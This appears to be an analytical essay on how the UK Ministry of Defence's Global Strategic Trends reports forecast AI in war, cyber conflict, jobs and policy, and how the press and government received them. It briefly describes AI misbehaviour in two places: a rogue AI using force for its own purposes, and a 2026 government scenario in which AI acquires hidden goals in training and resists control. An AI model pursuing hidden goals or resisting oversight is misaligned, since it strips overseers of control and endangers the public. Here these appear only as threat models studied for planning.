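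However, DCDC set a very high standard, since hardly any arms treaty has the wholehearted support of every country. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but it still led most other countries to give up the mines and destroy their stocks. Several members that fear Russia have recently left the treaty. Willing countries could make a similar agreement on autonomous weapons outside the consensus rule, and it would restrain some armies but not the most powerful ones.

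The report is less clear about responsibility. On page 130, DCDC says new law will have to govern the behaviour of AI in war and "allocate responsibility" for breaches "committed by them", meaning the machines. Courts can punish only people and, in some cases, organisations, so the difficult question is whether responsibility falls on the commander who sent the weapon, the operator who was watching it or the company that trained it.

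### Cheap drones and cyberattacks

On page 143, DCDC expected "cheap mass-produced swarming devices" to overwhelm defences. Page 139 describes an early example, in which Houthi rebels in Yemen used low-cost drones against Patriot batteries in Saudi Arabia. This has proved one of the best forecasts in the chapter. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force said it stopped over 90% of them, but dozens got through. The attacker can gain even when a drone is shot down, because a long-range drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million.

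DCDC was right about the price and number of drones but, so far, less right about swarming. In a true swarm, the drones coordinate with each other. Most drones in Ukraine have followed a programmed route or had a human pilot. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but they have not been widely used.

DCDC called cyberspace "the ideal environment" for AI (page 144). It expected automatic defences that adapt to new threats, and attacks that constantly probe for weaknesses and generate new methods. It didn't explain why cyberspace is ideal, but an AI there needs no motors or cameras and can try an attack thousands of times using few resources.

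This forecast has also come true, well before 2050. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. AI systems have also found and repaired software flaws by themselves, for example in a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that ended in August 2025. DCDC does not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more, which is what a planner would most want to know.

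### National rivalry and reluctant programmers

DCDC's regional chapters briefly discuss who might lead in military AI. DCDC says that East Asia, and China in particular, has advanced research and "deep pools of data" (page 178). By 2050, it says, China will probably be able to establish military superiority in the western Pacific, with AI and automated systems playing an important part (page 182). It also says that Russia's rearmament will include autonomous systems and robotics, that Russia is running short of young men, and that a third of its recruits are unfit for active service (page 229). DCDC does not connect the rearmament plans to the lack of recruits, although a shortage of soldiers is a strong reason to buy robots.

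The North America chapter discusses the American technological lead without mentioning AI. On page 236, DCDC says that China's spending on research and development rose from 25% of the American level in 2005 to 90% in 2016, and that the United States may struggle to stay ahead. This omission is strange because American companies were already among the leading developers of AI.

Armed forces depend on companies for AI. DCDC thought that many countries would struggle to recruit specialists who could earn millions elsewhere, and that some programmers would refuse military work (page 144). It expected China and Russia to insist that technology firms develop military capabilities, which could give the two countries a significant advantage.

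Programmers were already refusing to work on military AI when DCDC published the report. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. But OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

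DCDC did not foresee that a Western government would also put pressure on a company. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic was willing to do military work but refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon threatened to use a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. An American company can at least sue its government and argue with it in public, which is much harder in China or Russia, but the difference is smaller than DCDC assumed.

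DCDC also thought one company could conceivably supply essential capabilities to both sides in a war (page 137). Something like this happened in Ukraine, where both armies used the satellite internet service Starlink, though Russian units got their terminals through middlemen.

### Whether AI could change the nature of war

In the chapter's boldest claim, DCDC thinks it plausible that by 2050, "or perhaps before", automation and AI will have changed the nature of war as well as its character (p. 145). In military theory, the character of war is how people fight, which changes with every new weapon. The nature of war is what makes it war, and most theorists hold that this stays the same.

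The orthodox view of war comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832). He defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will, and described it as a mixture of violent passion, chance and political purpose. DCDC argues that AI could weaken the first two. The "hyper-logical calculations" of machines might remove passion, and robots would leave less room for chance (page 19). If the vital battles took place in cyberspace, violence might diminish too.

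These arguments are weaker than they look. Clausewitz associated passion mainly with a country's people, not its soldiers, and a population can hate an enemy just as much when robots do the fighting. As for chance, machines that react to each other at high speed can produce unexpected results, as they did in the Flash Crash. A follower of Clausewitz would say that a conflict without violence was not a war, as Thomas Rid argued about cyberattacks in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013).

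Scholars disagreed at the time about whether AI would change the nature of war. Kenneth Payne of King's College London argued in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) that it would, because human psychology had until then been behind every decision to use force. In an article for the US Army journal *Parameters*, published a few months before GST 6, Frank Hoffman applied Clausewitz's three elements to autonomous weapons. He concluded that war would remain politically directed violence, full of friction, however intelligent the machines became. The foreword to GST 6 opens with a quotation from Hoffman about strategy, but the chapter on war does not mention his argument.

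Two pages later, DCDC undercuts its own claim by saying that AI and robotics could be "as transformational to warfare as radio and aviation". Almost nobody thinks radio and aircraft changed the nature of war, though they did change how armies fought.

Payne's argument is stronger than DCDC's because it concerns who decides to use force, whereas DCDC barely addresses Clausewitz's third element, political purpose. As long as people choose what a war is for, the war remains a political act, even if machines do all the fighting. That would change only if machines began to use force for purposes of their own. DCDC raised this possibility one page earlier, in its sentence about a rogue AI, but did not connect it to the nature of war.

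## How the press, scholars and government received the report

The Ministry of Defence launched GST 6 on 15 October 2018 as a warning about threats. Its launch notice, *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK*, quoted Gavin Williamson, then Defence Secretary, on "a world becoming rapidly more dangerous". He blamed states that break the rules, terrorists and "the technological race with our adversaries". The ministry also listed nuclear-armed regional powers, chemical weapons, missiles in the hands of armed groups and conflict over resources. The notice did not name AI. Its closest reference was a remark that DCDC's work had already helped to shape the ministry's approach to "future autonomous systems".

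Williamson's account was selective. DCDC says on page 128 of the report that armed conflict was taking a smaller proportion of lives than at any time since at least the end of the Middle Ages. Williamson could still have been right about the direction of change, since DCDC expected competition between states to intensify. But he was asking the Treasury for more money that autumn, which gave him a reason to stress danger.

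DCDC wrote about AI more calmly four days later in *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), a post for civil servants on the Foresight Projects blog. It mentioned AI alongside gene editing and longer lives, as a technology that would help people solve harder problems. It also suggested that officials use GST 6 as a head start for their own studies of the future. Few people outside government would have read the post.

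### Robot soldiers in the headlines

On launch day, The Independent published Gabbatiss's (2018) *Robot soldiers and ‘enhanced’ humans will fight future wars, defence experts say*, which reported that armies of robots and of people enhanced by gene editing and drugs would "likely" conduct future warfare. Electronic Design, an American engineering magazine, reprinted the story a day later as *Robot soldiers and ‘enhanced’ humans will fight future wars, defense experts say* (2018). The Week's press round-up, *Robots and ‘enhanced’ humans to fight future wars*, also included the Daily Mail's claim that genetically modified troops could be a reality within a generation.

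DCDC's wording was more cautious. The sentence that the newspapers quoted, from page 19, is about conflicts "fought increasingly by robots or autonomous systems", which DCDC thought "could change the very nature of warfare". The "could" applies to the nature of war, but DCDC more or less took it for granted that robots would do more of the fighting. On page 143 it called the use of combat machines under close human supervision "likely". Gabbatiss's "likely" is therefore fair for robots, and the headline's "will" is only somewhat too strong.

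The headline is much less fair about enhanced humans. On page 17, DCDC says only that enhancement technologies "present opportunities" for armed forces and that a willingness to use them "may" give one side an advantage. The Independent put this possibility alongside a forecast and stated both with the same certainty. Its headline also left out DCDC's expectation that people would stay central to decisions, although Gabbatiss quoted it in the story.

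Forces News' *What Are The Military Threats Of The Future* was more careful. Its headline was a question and its text described developments as "potential", although a picture caption mentioned the Terminator. Several of its sentences match The Independent's word for word. Gabbatiss credits the news agency PA with additional reporting, so both outlets probably used the same agency copy, and fewer journalists had probably read the report than the number of stories suggests.

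The sentences that both outlets quoted from GST 6 all come from pages 17 to 19. Neither outlet quoted the entry on AI, which is on page 17, directly below the entry on human enhancement. They did not report that DCDC wanted governments to build public trust in AI, or that it wanted a legal and ethical framework for using it. They also left out automated justice and the forecast that machines could take 20% to 40% of jobs in developed countries. The Week covered the effect of robots on work in half a sentence. These subjects would have affected far more readers than robot soldiers, but they were harder to illustrate, and people expect a defence ministry to write about war.

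### Trade and student press

The trade site Army Technology repeated the ministry's announcement, which didn't mention AI. *Mutant Super Soldiers Could Become Reality by 2048*, Adams's article for a Scottish technology site, led with telepathic troops and armies of robots, but also reported that people who lost their jobs to automation might protest violently.

City Security Magazine covered the economic passages best. It quoted DCDC on the speed of automation, the disruption of jobs and the malicious use of AI by "rogue actors". It did not mention autonomous weapons, so its readers got a very different picture of the report from The Independent's readers.

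Of these journalists, only Tebboth (2019), a student, quoted the entry on AI. His article *Defence report indicates dystopian reality*, in the University of Sussex student newspaper The Badger, quoted the line about machines learning to perceive, reason and plan. He complained that DCDC gave no answers "beyond the problems". That is accurate, although Carter and Lovegrove had said in the foreword that the report would identify issues "without offering solutions".

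Tebboth also wrote, wrongly, that the document does not explicitly mention lethal autonomous weapons. On pages 143 and 144, DCDC discusses machines that choose their own targets and the attempts to ban them. All his quotations come from the executive summary, which deals with lethal machines in a bullet point about the workforce on page 15, two pages before the entry on AI. DCDC is partly to blame for his mistake because it scattered its discussion of AI across the report.

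### Scholars and campaigners

Scholars have written very little about what GST 6 says on AI, and there seems to be no full academic review of it. Most mentions are library entries. The Inter-American Dialogue, a think tank in Washington, lists it in a catalogue of similar studies and reprints part of the UK Ministry of Defence's foreword. The Global Interagency Security Forum, a network of aid organisations, uses the ministry's own description. Military Geoscience's *DCDC's Global Strategic Trends* (2018) is a notice of a few lines and, like the other two, does not assess any of the report's claims.

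A session in July 2019 came closer to a discussion among specialists. *The UK Assessment of Future Competition* (Anderson, Maltby and colleagues, 2019) compared British and American views of future rivalry, and Malin Severin of DCDC presented GST 6. Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist, gave a separate talk on British AI strategy. According to his slides, AI at the time was good at recognising images and speech and at choosing actions in narrow tasks with vast amounts of data. He listed as weaknesses its need for a great deal of data, often labelled by people, and its very poor understanding of context.

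Wright used this to identify near-term uses in surveillance and logistics, and he advised preparing data sets and human-machine teams. Planners could act on that more easily than on DCDC's statement that many researchers expected "autonomous intelligence" by 2050. But his account of the limits was soon out of date, because the language models of the next few years handled context much better. He does not assess DCDC's claims in his slides.

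Campaigners had little reason to attack GST 6, since it is not policy. Tebboth linked it to *Off the Leash*, a report by the campaign group Drone Wars UK on autonomous drones and how British universities help to develop them. Parliament had already taken more interest in a different DCDC publication. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI criticised the definition of an autonomous system in DCDC's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which required the machine to understand "higher-level intent". Hardly any weapon could meet that standard, so the ministry could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still develop systems that other governments would call autonomous.

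Nobody seems to have systematically scored the forecasts in the series either. DCDC looked back briefly in the executive summary of the seventh edition, *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (2024), which says that in 2018 "many" people expected rivalry between states to stay below armed conflict because their economies depended on each other too much for war. DCDC does not say whether it shared this expectation. In GST 6 it had called the risk of war between states low "but not implausible" (page 125) and thought Russia unlikely to want a major conflict with the West (page 126).

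The passage does not check any forecast about AI. It also calls the 2010 edition the third, when it was the fourth.

### What the government did with it

DCDC promised "strategic implications projects" on page 9 of GST 6. The best-known public result is *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, which DCDC wrote with its German counterpart, the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning, and published in May 2021. The paper describes itself as a strategic implications project, and its subject is one of the 16 focus areas in GST 6.

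AI is a secondary topic in that paper. It argues that the side that best combines people and machines will win future wars, which is close to what DCDC had said on page 145 of GST 6. The paper adds that most work on such teams had focused on the machines and neglected the people. In 2018 DCDC had called for moral, ethical and legal limits on enhancement, but the 2021 paper says that defence cannot wait for others to settle the ethics.

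Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, the military command that DCDC belonged to, made its case to the public by pointing to rivals. *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021) cited French research on "enhanced soldiers" and quoted Florence Parly, the French defence minister, as saying "Not everyone shares our scruples". Competition from rivals is a good reason to study the technology but a weaker reason to use it, because an enhancement that harms soldiers or does not work would be a mistake even if an enemy adopted it first.

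The main public follow-up covered the same subject as the headlines and did not take up "Harnessing artificial intelligence". DCDC may have produced a classified project on AI. It had also discussed AI at some length five months before GST 6, in a concept note on human-machine teaming.

The report's influence on policy is harder to trace. DCDC used parts of GST 6 for the National Risk Assessment, the government's register of emergencies that could hit Britain. The Ministry of Defence says in the seventh edition (page 7) that every edition has informed top-level strategy, including the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 statement of foreign and defence policy. It does not say how much influence GST 6 had, or give an example of a decision or passage that came from it.

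The Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 and its accompanying policy statement closely match DCDC's advice. The strategy makes trust one of its main aims and warns that adversaries will exploit AI, and the policy statement sets out ethical principles. But these views were already common among Britain's allies. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO did so in October 2021. British officials would probably have written much the same documents if DCDC had never published GST 6.

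### The seventh edition

The UK Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition, GST 7, on 27 September 2024 and marked GST 6 as archived the same day. GST 7 has 456 pages and covers the period to 2055. The ministry said the new edition would be important evidence for the Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in June 2025.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two editions. GST 7 has a section on AI, starting on page 396, that covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video).

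| | GST 6 (2018) | GST 7 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most advanced AI** | Machines that think and act by themselves, by 2050 according to "many researchers" | AI that can write or develop itself, in "the longer term" |
| **Jobs** | Automation could take 20% to 40% of jobs in developed countries | Generative AI may disrupt job markets (no figure in the AI section) |
| **War** | AI could change the nature of war by 2050 | No mention of AI in the short version's summary of the chapter on war |
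| **Dependence on AI** | Not a focus area | One of 22 global trends |

Neither edition discusses general-purpose AI by name in its main passages on AI. GST 7 comes closer to the idea, because it describes chatbots that can do many kinds of work and calls AI that improves itself "not an implausible development" (page 398). This is a clear advance on the 2018 edition, which mentioned a "singularity" without explaining it. But the consequences DCDC draws from self-improving AI are strangely small: personalised computer games, virtual holidays in space and jobs in virtual worlds. The passage does not discuss whether people could control a system that rewrites itself. DCDC's timing also looks slow, since AI companies were already using AI to write much of their own software by 2026.

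The AI section again relies on weak evidence. On page 397, DCDC says AI is likely to surpass people on "image-based tasks" by 2030, citing a news article about GPT-3, a language model that could not process images. The researchers were testing its reasoning and had to convert visual puzzles into text first. DCDC had also claimed in 2018 that AI was already better than people at identifying faces, which is an image-based task.

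GST 7 covers bias much better than GST 6, which did not discuss how a program can learn prejudice from police or court records. GST 7 explains the general problem with a medical example. During the pandemic, developers trained programs to judge how ill COVID patients were from chest X-rays. The most seriously ill patients in the training data had been lying down for their scans, so the programs rated other patients who were lying down as more seriously ill.

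The 2024 edition says less about jobs than the 2018 edition, at least in its section on AI, which gives them one sentence. In its summary of the economy chapter, the Ministry of Defence's short version says that automation will grow in importance but does not mention unemployment. Leaving out a doubtful percentage is no great loss, but there was more to say about jobs in 2024 because generative AI threatened office workers whom earlier automation had mostly spared.

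The summary of the chapter on war has changed even more. DCDC ended its 2018 executive summary with robots and the nature of war. In the short version of GST 7, it stresses alliances, nuclear weapons and resilience, and says that "mass and conventional means" of projecting power will remain important. The war in Ukraine probably explains this, since both armies were using drones in huge numbers but also needed artillery shells and soldiers.

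Trend 8 of 22 in GST 7 is that societies and economies "will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". GST 6 had warned about relying on electricity and satellites but did not treat reliance on AI as a separate subject. On page 396, GST 7 suggests "edge" AI as a partial remedy. This runs on the user's device, such as a car or a phone, so it can keep working when the network fails. It does not protect users from a faulty program or from forgetting how to do the work themselves. DCDC tested large language models in its research for GST 7, and its staff always checked the results.

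### Scenarios for 2030

The government has since produced a study with a much shorter range. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, updated a 2023 set of scenarios with help from the AI Security Institute and others. The new set runs only to 2030:

1. People use AI widely, but law, public attitudes and safety rules limit what it does alone, and the economy gains little.
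2. Many countries and companies compete at the frontier, and criminals and other attackers gain faster than defenders.
3. AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, but people stay involved in most of them and new jobs appear.
4. AI reaches that level from 2029 and displaces a large proportion of office workers, while most of the profits go abroad.
5. AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029, and has hidden goals that lead it to resist control.

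AI drives all five of these futures. The Office varied what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how fast people adopt it, and relations between countries, so a department can test a plan against fast or slow progress in AI itself. DCDC based the four worlds in GST 6 (2018) on politics. Technology also advances at different speeds in those worlds, but the speed depends on how power is spread and how far the actors cooperate.

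The fifth scenario also treats seriously a possibility that DCDC attributed in 2018 only to an unnamed "some". In it, AI systems acquire hidden goals by accident in training and already have significant control over critical systems, so they do not need anyone's permission to kill.

The short range makes the scenarios easier to check, and Global Government Forum reports that the Office asks departments to choose measures that would show which scenario is unfolding. A longer-range study like GST is still useful for some purposes, since a warship ordered in 2026 may still be in service in 2060. But the ministry will have to decide long before 2060 how much of that ship's work to give to machines, and in three of the five scenarios AI does at least most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030.
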